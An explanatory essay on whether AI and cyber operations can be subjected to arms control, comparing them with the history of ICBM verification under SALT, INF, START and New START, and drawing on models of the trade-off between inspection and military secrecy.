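# Can AI and cyber operations be brought under arms control? The comparison with intercontinental missiles and the case for limiting escalation risks instead

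## What is the dispute about?

Arms control means that states, usually rivals, agree to limit the weapons they hold or how they use them. The best-known agreements cover intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 km. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) agreed to limit how many they had and checked each other's compliance. Armed forces now also rely on artificial intelligence (AI), for instance to pick targets out of sensor data or to steer drones, and on cyber operations, which use computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage others' systems. Analysts disagree about whether states can bring AI and cyber operations under arms control and, if they can, what an agreement should limit.

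In *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (December 2020), Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security studies at the Arms Control Association in Washington, described both sides of the dispute. He wrote that AI and cyber operations "are said to pose a particularly severe challenge to arms control" because states cannot quantify and monitor them as easily as intercontinental ballistic missiles. He replied that people who consider only this difficulty fail to grasp the distinctive ways in which these technologies endanger peace.

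Klare replies that states should identify and restrict the particular uses that could turn a conventional war nuclear. He does not argue that anybody can count algorithms or malicious software, so his reply does not refute the sceptical half. The two halves could both be true, and much then depends on whether an agreement about uses needs less checking than an agreement about numbers, or only a different sort of checking.

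### Limits, rules and checking

A capability limit restricts what a state may build or own. New START, the last treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, contained several, including a cap of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on each side. It expired in February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, which also gives the warhead cap. A conduct rule restricts what a state may do with what it owns. Klare's suggested first step, a joint pledge by the nuclear powers not to launch cyberattacks on one another's nuclear command systems, is a conduct rule because a state could sign it and keep all its malicious software.

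Part of the dispute is over what "arms control" means. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, define it to include restrictions on developing, testing, producing, deploying or using a weapon, so rules of conduct count. Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, used a narrower definition. In *International Security in Cyberspace* (2020), he wrote that traditional arms control works by hard prohibitions and tries to regulate "the availability of things". He rejected it for cyberspace on those grounds and recommended voluntary norms of behaviour, which a reader using the broader definition might well call arms control.

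Verification is how one party to an agreement judges whether another is keeping it. *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), divides it into three stages: monitoring what the parties do, analysing the information, and reaching a judgement on compliance. That judgement is often political, because governments weigh more than the technical findings. A state can monitor from outside with its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means, or send inspectors in.

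In 1988 the UN Disarmament Commission drew up sixteen principles of verification, beginning with the principle that adequate and effective verification is an essential element of every arms limitation agreement. Yet nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to Uppsala University (2026), which considers this a deliberate but fragile political choice. The figure is a problem for both sides of the dispute, because states evidently do sign agreements that nobody can check, but such agreements may not be worth much if the parties stop trusting each other.

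### Four claims in one complaint

The complaint that nobody can quantify and monitor AI or cyber operations combines four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

One objection is that nobody can define the weapon. Ford argues that any definition used to ban "weapons" in cyberspace will cover technology that civilians need, miss whole categories of weaponry, or both. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a similar point about AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. The same foundation model (a large general-purpose AI system that people adapt to many tasks) can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email campaign and help to design proteins, all in one day, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the section containing this passage. Fujimoto and Benz avoid part of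 the difficulty by defining military AI as AI systems that national military institutions develop, operate or use. This definition makes clear whose systems it covers, but it puts a program that translates documents in the same category as one that selects targets.

Another claim is that states could not count these weapons even if they agreed on what to count. States can count warheads and weigh poison gas, but in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, Borghard and Lonergan (2018) ask how a state could count virtual weapons that nobody can destroy and that their owner could regenerate without end. An exploit, for example, is code that uses a flaw in software to gain access or cause an effect. A thousand copies give an attacker little more than one does, and deleting a copy in front of an inspector does not show whether others remain. On AI, Dodge and Hochberg say that states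 compete over computing time on specialised chips, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), engineers and electricity, and that none of these lends itself to inspections or ceilings.

Inspections would also expose secrets. Borghard and Lonergan reason that because programmers can write malicious software almost anywhere, inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks and would learn where those networks are weak. A satellite can photograph a missile field passively, but the nearest equivalent in cyberspace is to break into the other side's networks and look around. A state that catches the intruder may not be able to tell a compliance check from espionage or preparation for an attack, so monitoring could set off the crisis that the agreement was meant to prevent. AI poses a partly different problem. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear verification relies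 on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, while AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen.

The last of the four claims is that even an accurate count would not measure strength. Some cyber weapons lack what Borghard and Lonergan call "universal lethality," because an attacker often needs tools and access prepared for one particular target, and those may be useless against the next. They think the skill of the operators is easier to gauge than the size of the arsenal, but they doubt that any agreement could cap a quality like skill, particularly when governments are not the only ones that have it. Similarly, better algorithms let an AI developer get more capability out of the same amount of computing, so the capability allowed under a fixed limit on computing could keep growing.

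These claims do not apply equally to the two kinds of agreement. A rule against attacking nuclear command systems would not require the parties to count malicious software or agree on whose is better. They would still have to define the forbidden act, detect violations and identify who committed them. Problems of definition and observation can recur at each of those steps.

### The dangers Klare had in mind

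Klare's reply depends on the concept of strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear state gains by striking first or fears that it must. The glossary of his later report, *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare 2023), distinguishes two kinds. Under arms race stability, neither adversary has an incentive to build up its strategic nuclear forces. Under crisis stability, which is Klare's main concern, the prospect of retaliation deters each from launching a nuclear first strike.

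Two things keep a crisis stable in this sense. One is a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate, such as missiles on submarines at sea. The other is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, communication links and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. (Klare and some other authors use "nuclear C3I" for much the same thing.) The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the American version consists of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. It has to work during and after an attack on the United States.

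Some systems that serve nuclear forces also serve conventional ones. One group of hardened American communications satellites, for example, carries messages for both. The physicist James Acton named this sharing of systems or sites entanglement. It means that an attack on one force also hits the other. Klare assumes that no major power would choose a nuclear exchange, but he writes that the three largest military powers all have doctrines that call for striking radars, missile batteries and command centres at the very start of a conventional war. The danger is inadvertent escalation, in which a state's action brings nuclear war closer although the state did not expect it to.

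Klare sees four routes by which new technology could bring it about.

- Swarms of autonomous weapons, sent to find and destroy ships, radars and command sites, could look to the state under attack like the opening of a nuclear first strike.
- Hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, could hit the same targets with almost no warning, and many of the designs can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.
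- A cyberattack on early-warning and command systems, meant to cripple an enemy's conventional defence, could convince its leaders that a nuclear attack was imminent.
- AI decision aids, which sort sensor data, estimate the enemy's intentions and propose responses, could recommend extreme measures on ambiguous signals because they cannot judge political context and an enemy can hack or deceive them.

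The difficulty that sceptics see in limiting AI and cyber operations does not apply to hypersonic missiles, which are physical objects that states could count much as they count ICBMs. There may be other obstacles to limiting these missiles.

Diplomacy up to 2020 mostly addressed harms other than nuclear escalation. Klare lists three: autonomous weapons that cannot tell civilians from soldiers, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and military AI that is unreliable or biased. He thought the efforts to address each of them were worthwhile. For escalation, he proposed a series of steps rather than a single treaty, from meetings of experts to binding agreements.

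### Three positions

Klare did not name anyone who held the view he was answering. Some people do hold it, although several of them agree with him on more points than his wording suggests.

Dodge and Hochberg are the clearest sceptics of any agreement. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. They also object on political grounds, which would apply even if counting were perfect. They expect China to sign an AI agreement only for advantage and then to cheat, while American law holds the United States to its commitments, and they cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on nuclear treaties. They put the likelihood that a treaty would limit the most advanced work in autocratic states at "essentially zero". Instead, they want strict unilateral export controls that keep chips, remote access to computing, software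 and expertise from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That policy also depends on keeping track of chips, and they concede that present enforcement has gaps.

Klare favours limits on dangerous conduct, but he has not given up on capability limits where they might work. His 2023 report still allows for eliminating certain types of weapons and for limits on numbers. Ford, like Borghard and Lonergan, firmly rejects traditional arms control for cyberspace, yet their views on limiting conduct are close to Klare's. Ford backs non-binding norms and deterrence of states that break them. Borghard and Lonergan favour confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information or opening lines of communication, which reduce risk without setting limits. Their longer article, *Confidence Building Measures*, points out that states have already agreed on some of these for cyberspace.

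Members of this group differ on whether a conduct rule needs verification. The researcher Helene Pleil, whose team interviewed experts on the question, said in Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* that the focus must be on banning certain actions because experts see no chance of verifying anything else, given how far inspectors would have to intrude. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) consider a total ban on military AI unworkable but think states could prohibit some applications, provided that everyone knows which uses the ban covers and states can verify one another's compliance. Amy Nelson raises a further worry in her lecture slides, that confidence-building measures themselves rely on what people can see and count.

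**Some researchers think part of AI can be counted.** They would count compute, which means either the computing work used to train and run AI models or the chips that do it. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, examined mechanisms for checking compliance with AI arms control, and the case has since become more specific. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power, and Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, regards such a run as a reasonably visible industrial event. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set quantity of computation and prohibit undeclared, unmonitored large runs. The agreement would not cap computation, but it would give each side warning of what the other was building.

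Daley makes his proposal conditional on both governments valuing warning more than concealment, which is unlikely if either expects a lead in AI to become permanent. Monitors could learn military and commercial secrets, and compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. The proposal also does not cover cyber tools, which none of these writers offers a way to count.

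## How were ICBMs counted, and was it ever easy?

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify a limit on missiles, partly because their military missiles looked much like civilian rockets. Comparisons between missiles and software usually skip this period and use the missile treaties as they stood after decades of negotiation.

In 1962, American intelligence agencies using new reconnaissance satellites concluded that they knew where the main sites of the Soviet space programme were. But the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its space rockets and its military missiles, so analysts could not easily tell whether a rocket on its pad would carry a satellite or a warhead. When the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, it therefore asked for extensive ground inspections at space launch sites as well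 as missile bases. Moscow refused, and the talks failed.

Within a few years the problem had largely gone away, though not through negotiation. Space rockets grew larger to lift heavier payloads, kept using liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites with a lot of equipment around them. Meanwhile, the Soviet military began putting its ICBMs into hardened underground silos. By 1971 American analysts could tell the two apart, which they attributed to differences in boosters and launch sites rather than to better cameras. Some scholars think satellites played a larger role. The superpowers also wanted an agreement more than before, after the Cuban missile crisis and with their forces closer to equal. Still, American negotiators stopped demanding the inspections they had insisted on in 1964, which suggests that distinguishability, the ease of telling military from civilian use, made a difference.

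### Silos seen from orbit

In the Interim Agreement of 1972, one of the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union undertook not to start building additional fixed, land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July of that year. They agreed to check compliance only with their own satellites and sensors. The Soviets had rejected inspections because they feared espionage (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Silos suited this method because they are large construction projects that don't move, so satellites can photograph them repeatedly.

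A photograph of a closed silo does not show whether there is a missile inside, let alone how many spare missiles are in a warehouse. The negotiators therefore limited launchers and counted each one as a missile. SALT II, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, did the same when it was signed in 1979. It equated the 5,500 km threshold for an ICBM with the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. This threshold still defines an ICBM, although it is based on the two countries' geography rather than on missile technology.

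SALT II capped launchers and bombers at 2,400, and later 2,250, with a lower ceiling of 1,320 for missiles able to carry several warheads to separate targets. In a data statement accompanying the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), the Soviet delegation declared forces that included 950 launchers on submarines and 156 heavy bombers. Verification still involved no presence on the other side's territory, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group.

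To make this work, the parties had to agree not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them, which ruled out jamming a satellite or draping nets over mobile missiles.

Satellite images did not settle every dispute. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists "special-purpose silos" among the alleged Soviet breaches of the Interim Agreement. The Soviets said these new holes were launch-control facilities, not missile launchers. Both sides could agree that the holes existed and still disagree about whether they counted. In 1986 President Reagan abandoned the SALT II limits because, he said, the Soviets had exceeded the permitted number of launchers and bombers, encrypted data from missile tests, and developed a second new type of ICBM, the SS-25, when the treaty allowed only one.

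### Declarations, fences and neutrons

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors onto each other's bases. It banned all of the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, so it did not cover ICBMs. But it gave both governments practice with inspections, which they then extended to ICBMs in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991.

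Each government began by declaring to the other how many missiles it had, of what types and at which sites, and it updated the figures as they changed. A government could lie, but Baker argues that a detailed lie is much easier to expose than a vague one. If Russia declares only a national total, the United States needs to know about many sites to prove the figure false, but if Russia declares a number for every base, a visit to one base may be enough. Serial numbers on the missiles helped in the same way, because they made it harder to replace a declared missile with another.

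Mobile missiles were harder to count because they do not stay in fixed silos that satellites can photograph. One solution was to check for them as they left the factory. About 30 monitors from each country lived beside a missile plant in the other, at sites including Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. They did not enter the plant, but they watched the perimeter fence and checked anything leaving through the gates that was large enough to hold a banned missile, using tape measures, scales and, when necessary, an X-ray scanner.

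Even then, looking at a missile was not always enough to identify it. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile, but permitted the SS-25, an ICBM that Reagan had complained about under SALT II. Fujimoto and Benz describe the two as identical from the outside, but an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one. Warheads emit neutrons that pass through a missile's casing, so experts developed a detector that measured them from outside and could tell the two missiles apart with little disruption to the base. The method worked because the permitted and forbidden missiles differed physically and both governments could accept an instrument that measured the difference.

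START also needed rules for things that inspectors would not see. According to the treaty text published by the U.S. State Department, each launch canister, the tube in which a mobile missile travels, "shall be considered to contain an ICBM" from the day it first left the plant where workers installed the missile. The canister stopped counting only after the missile was launched or removed for elimination. Warheads were also counted by convention. The negotiators assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and every missile of that type counted as carrying that number, regardless of how many it actually carried. To support those numbers, the parties exchanged telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight.

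These rules produced totals that overstated what the United States could fire. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, a State Department fact sheet, records that after the United States deactivated its Peacekeeper ICBM, the empty silos still counted as "deployed" launchers. Another 96 launch tubes on four Trident submarines also counted, although the tubes could no longer hold a ballistic missile. But Russian officials could check the totals without asking what was in any particular tube.

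### What New START counted

New START, signed in 2010 and in force from February 2011, replaced some of these assumptions with direct counting. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) sets out three limits for each side:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers.
- 800 launchers for those missiles, plus heavy bombers, whether deployed or not.
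- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers.

The ceiling of 800 was meant to prevent what negotiators call breakout. A state with hundreds of empty launchers could stay within the limit on deployed missiles and then quickly load them. The parties did not cap missiles in storage, but as the Arms Control Association explains, each side had to keep them at specified places away from its deployment sites and let the other side inspect them there.

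For missiles, the parties now counted reentry vehicles, the cone-shaped bodies that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Bombers were still counted by convention, with each deployed heavy bomber counting as one warhead however many weapons it could carry. A state that replaced a single-warhead missile with a bomber able to carry a dozen weapons would therefore keep the same total. As a result, the figure of 1,550 did not measure how many weapons either side could deliver.

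Under New START, the United States and Russia each declared their totals twice a year, including the number of warheads on deployed missiles at each missile or submarine base. Between declarations, each notified the other when a missile was moved, stored or eliminated. The United States, for instance, eliminated six Minuteman III ICBMs in 2024, three of them by test launch. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number. The treaty did not place monitors at the factory gate, which Baker attributes to reports that the practice was expensive and not very useful. Instead, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could look for it.

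Each side could also carry out 18 inspections a year, as the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010) announced when the treaty was signed. Ten of these, known as Type One, were at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were at sites with only non-deployed ones. On a Type One visit to a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many reentry vehicles were on every deployed missile there. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened it. The hosts could hide the design of the reentry vehicles under covers, but NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* notes that each one needed its own cover, so the inspectors could still count them. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit organisation in Washington.)

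This procedure gave inspectors one number they were entitled to know and revealed very little about how the warhead worked. This was possible because a warhead is a solid object, which inspectors could still count when it was covered.

### What a sample can catch

Inspectors who look at one missile in a base are taking a sample, and the value of a sample depends on arithmetic. Suppose that a treaty covers 200 declared sites, that 10 of them break the rules, and that inspectors visit 20 chosen at random. The number of ways to choose 20 sites from 200 is written C(200,20). The number of ways to choose 20 that all happen to be among the 190 honest sites is C(190,20). Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that the inspectors miss every violation, so the chance that they catch at least one is

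1 − C(190,20)/C(200,20) ≈ 0.66, or about 66%.

Visiting 20 sites, a tenth of the total, gives inspectors about a 66% chance of catching the cheat. If they draw a fresh sample each year and the violations continue, the chance of catching them at least once in three years rises to about 96%. Each extra visit in the same year helps less than the one before, so doubling the number to 40 raises the chance only to about 90%. If just one site breaks the rules, 20 visits have a 10% chance of finding it.

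The same reasoning applies to New START's warhead checks, which covered at most ten missiles a year out of several hundred. If one missile in 20 carried more warheads than its owner had declared, ten random checks would expose a false declaration about 40% of the time. Though low, that chance may be enough to deter a government that would have to explain itself if caught. The State Department lists this deterrent effect among the benefits of inspections.

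The formula needs a known total, because inspectors can draw a sample only from a list. If the 10 offending sites are secret and missing from the list of 200, visiting all 200 will catch none of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, originally concentrated on facilities that states had declared. Iraq used secret ones and, by Baker's account, had nearly made nuclear weapons by the early 1990s. Governments then gave the agency broader powers to look for undeclared sites, although it still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services. Inspectors under the missile treaties also visited only declared facilities, and both governments relied on satellites and spies to find secret ones.

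The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they see. If they recognised only half, the 66% in the example would fall to about 40%. An extra reentry vehicle on a missile is hard to mistake for anything else, but the SS-20 was less obvious and took a lot of effort. Anyone who proposes to sample data centres or computer networks has to say what the list would contain and what an inspector would see there that proves a breach.

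### How much checking is enough?

A government can't decide whether to sign a treaty based on a percentage alone. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a Congressional Research Service report, the traditional American test is whether the United States can detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. A treaty can pass this test even if small violations would go unnoticed. But deciding which violations are significant and how much time is enough is not a purely technical matter.

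The 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban depended partly on such a decision. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban seemed to require visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. Each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, weighed against how much spying it would have to tolerate. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert.

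A hypothetical case shows how little scientific basis there was for either figure. If there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year and one was a secret test, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but it is hard to see why a risk that was acceptable with seven inspections should be intolerable with three. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. They eventually signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive checking.

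Daley draws here on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who has described how politicians used technical doubt. One real worry was that a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on the geology, the construction of the cavity and any other traces the work left. Opponents of a test ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out. The physics limited what either side could plausibly claim, but it could not determine how much risk was acceptable.

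New START similarly divided experts. In 2010 Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association judged it effectively verifiable, arguing that satellites had improved since START, the United States knew Russian forces better, and relations were much warmer. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, thought the older treaties had been stronger. He preferred counting rules based on how many warheads a missile could carry, a ban on encrypted telemetry, and permanent monitors at the factory, and he considered Russia a serial violator. Both men were judging largely the same procedures, and much of their disagreement was about Russia.

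Later events have weakened Thielmann's argument from warmer relations. The United States and Russia suspended inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending data, though it promised to stay within the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data. For about three years, therefore, the two countries had the limits but almost none of the agreed checks.

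Inspections helped mainly with counting warheads. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* (2023) judged that both sides could probably still count missiles, launchers and bombers from outside with fairly high confidence, but that confidence in the warhead limit would decline. The State Department reached a similar conclusion about 2024. It was highly confident that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits, but judged that Russia was probably close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and may at times have slightly exceeded it. The department therefore could not certify that Russia was complying. It did not find that the noncompliance described in its report threatened American national security, and it admitted that even full inspections would have left some uncertainty about the exact number of warheads.

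### Treaties between rivals and safeguards within states

Writers on AI often borrow from two nuclear systems at once, the missile treaties and the IAEA's inspections. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) argue that the two should be kept separate. IAEA safeguards apply within a state and are meant to detect, in good time, any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material from civilian use. A state that refuses safeguards is itself in breach. In arms control verification, states agree on a restriction and a way to check it, and each then judges whether the other's observed behaviour is consistent with the agreement. The methods range from very intrusive ones, as under the INF Treaty, to entirely remote ones, such as the sensor network built to detect nuclear tests.

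The two systems differ in who is inspected. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure their nuclear material. The agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive kinds. It can set that standard because it knows how much material each state has declared and can sample it. The missile treaties bound two states that kept their weapons and inspected each other on equal terms. Panda and McKeon say that people who work on AI usually apply the IAEA model to computing inside a country. The missile treaties are a closer precedent for a promise between nuclear rivals not to attack each other's command systems, and they worked only while both rivals were willing to take part.

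That willingness ended before the treaty expired. In September 2025 President Putin proposed that both sides keep to New START's central limits for a year after its expiry. President Trump called this a good idea, but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States had not formally answered when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later the Russian foreign minister said that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

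Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names two main obstacles to an extension: Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about whether the US arsenal was large enough given China's nuclear build-up. Neither concerns inspectors' ability to count reentry vehicles. This supports Panda and McKeon's view that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though technology has also been a limit. The failed freeze of 1964 only partly fits that view. Moscow refused to admit inspectors for political reasons, but Washington had asked for inspections at space launch sites because the rockets there looked like missiles.

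## Why can some weapons be limited and others not?

Moscow refused American inspectors in 1964 but admitted them under the 1987 INF Treaty. Relations had changed by then, but the two governments had also worked out inspections that revealed fewer secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom limit their weapons in large part because inspections can reveal military secrets.

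Coe and Vaynman argue that two rivals could save the money spent on an arms race by agreeing to whatever division of power it would have produced. In their account, rivals don't do this because inspectors looking for a banned weapon also learn where a base is weak and what else is on it, a problem they call the transparency-security trade-off. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect.

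### Too little monitoring and too much

In one model of arms control, state B could secretly build a new weapon, and state A watches for this. For a deal to hold, A must be likely enough to catch B cheating that B does better by complying, which sets a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, because A must not learn so much that it would do better by attacking B or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible.

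The minimum follows from a comparison. Leaving out a small discount for delayed payoffs, B has no reason to cheat when

S × [λ + t(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k

On the right, k is the cost of one round of secret investment, λ is the chance that it produces the weapon, and G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under A's punishment. On the left, S is the value the deal saves by avoiding a conflict, which is the most A can offer B for complying and so the most B can lose. The bracket is B's chance of losing S, given that a finished weapon always becomes known and A detects an unfinished effort with probability t.

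In an invented example of how a deal can become impossible, the two states have 100 to divide. A conflict would leave A with 80 and B with 10 and destroy the other 10, so S is 10. A round of investment costs B 1 and has a 10% chance of producing the weapon, which would raise B's share in a conflict from 10 to 90. The temptation to cheat is then 0.1 × 80 − 1 = 7. The expected loss, 10 × (0.1 + 0.9t), reaches 7 when t is about 0.67, so A has to catch B about two times in three.

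B can also throw the inspectors out and arm openly, which is worth about 17 to it. A deal has to give B at least that, leaving A with no more than 83. If inspections would let A gain more than 83 from a conflict, A will not keep the deal. Now suppose A's own satellites would catch B 20% of the time, and each further ten percentage points of detection takes access that would shift 1 from B to A in a conflict. A's prospects reach 83 when detection is at 50%, well short of 67%, so no amount of inspection works. If the same access gave away half as much, A would reach 83 only at 80%, and any level between about 70% and 80% would do. (The minimum rises slightly because A, with better prospects in a conflict, can promise B less.)

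In the model, if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. This assumes that A may miss a violation but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state that complied might be punished anyway.

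### Battleships, palaces and missile plants

The record between the world wars fits the model well. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was sure it would hear of one. A limit on bombers would have needed inspectors, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain did not want inspectors to see how low its stocks of war material were, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

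Iraq is a more debatable case. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off, but that is hard to know. They treat American hostility as largely a response to the weapons, and a government that wanted Saddam gone for other reasons might have invaded even after a clean inspection report.

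In the INF negotiations, the United States and the Soviet Union at first could not agree on inspections, but later did. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections of missile-related sites at any time and in any place. Moscow refused, and American officials then concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The two governments reached agreement after they settled for narrower access and judged that the risk had become small.

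A neutral monitor that reported only on compliance could in principle remove the trade-off. But each state would have to trust that its rival had not infiltrated the monitor, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that.

### Two properties of a technology

Coe and Vaynman remark that warships should be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) develops this into a general theory of technologies. Vaynman and Volpe point out that nearly every weapon has some civilian counterpart, so calling a technology "dual use" explains little, and they divide the idea into two properties.

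Distinguishability determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. Vaynman and Volpe score it on four attributes:

- physical features, such as size and shape;
- development, meaning how far the military and civilian versions share equipment and production methods;
- deployment, meaning whether armed forces use the technology in recognisable ways;
- the speed with which a state could convert civilian versions to military use.

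Integration determines how much harm monitoring does. A technology with many uses is found alongside many other secrets, so inspectors who come to check one weapon can learn about others. Vaynman and Volpe score integration by how many uses a technology has and by its marginal cost, because cheap technologies spread. They score integration in the armed forces and in the civilian economy separately, and assume that governments worry about military secrets first.

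They applied the scheme to every technology that states have used in the industrial era as a weapon or weapons platform, and checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. The final list has 24 technologies. Several changed character over time, so the data cover 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes, including ICBMs after 1970. Few obstacles. | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. Inspections risk exposing secrets, but states often need few of them. |
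| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Treaties need close inspection, but states can often tolerate it. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones after 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology after 1953 and space technology after 1970. The "dead zone". |

Nuclear technology shows why arms control is easier when a technology has few uses. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. But inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's army. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no wider military danger. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

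Cyber weapons score badly on both properties, partly because a bank's security team may use the same tools as an attacker, whereas ICBMs after 1970 score well on both. Anyone who uses the missile treaties as a model for AI or cyber agreements is therefore relying on one of the two most favourable of the 29 episodes.

### The anti-satellite talks, 1978 to 1989

The fullest test of the theory is a negotiation between the same countries as in the missile talks, but over a different technology. In the 1960s American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear weapons from orbit in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, they included no procedure for checking compliance. American officials thought their intelligence was good enough, and neither side had much reason to cheat, since a missile was a cheaper way to deliver a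 warhead.

During the 1970s this became harder. Spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Conventional forces and businesses also began to use satellites much more, so inspecting one closely could reveal more.

President Carter wanted a verifiable ban on anti-satellite (ASAT) weapons. His national security adviser, Brzezinski, briefed the American team for a round of talks that began in Helsinki on 8 June 1978 (*Instructions to US Delegation to ASAT Talks with the Soviets*, 1978) and for another in Bern in January 1979 (*Instructions to the US Delegation to the ASAT Talks with the Soviets*, 1979). The Soviets were already ahead in developing these weapons. In June 1978, NZPA-Reuter's *Talks aim to curb killer satellites* cited American experts as saying that Soviet craft had twice blown up targets in orbit. It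 added that Moscow seemed to be watching the development of the Space Shuttle, the reusable American spacecraft.

The Shuttle became a main obstacle in the talks on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put it on the list of banned systems, and some Soviet analysts feared it could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Americans considered it a civilian vehicle and refused, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that it would never attack a satellite. The Americans also worried about weapons hidden on Soviet satellites. According to a State Department history, the Shuttle dispute and disagreement over how to define an anti-satellite capability both hindered the talks.

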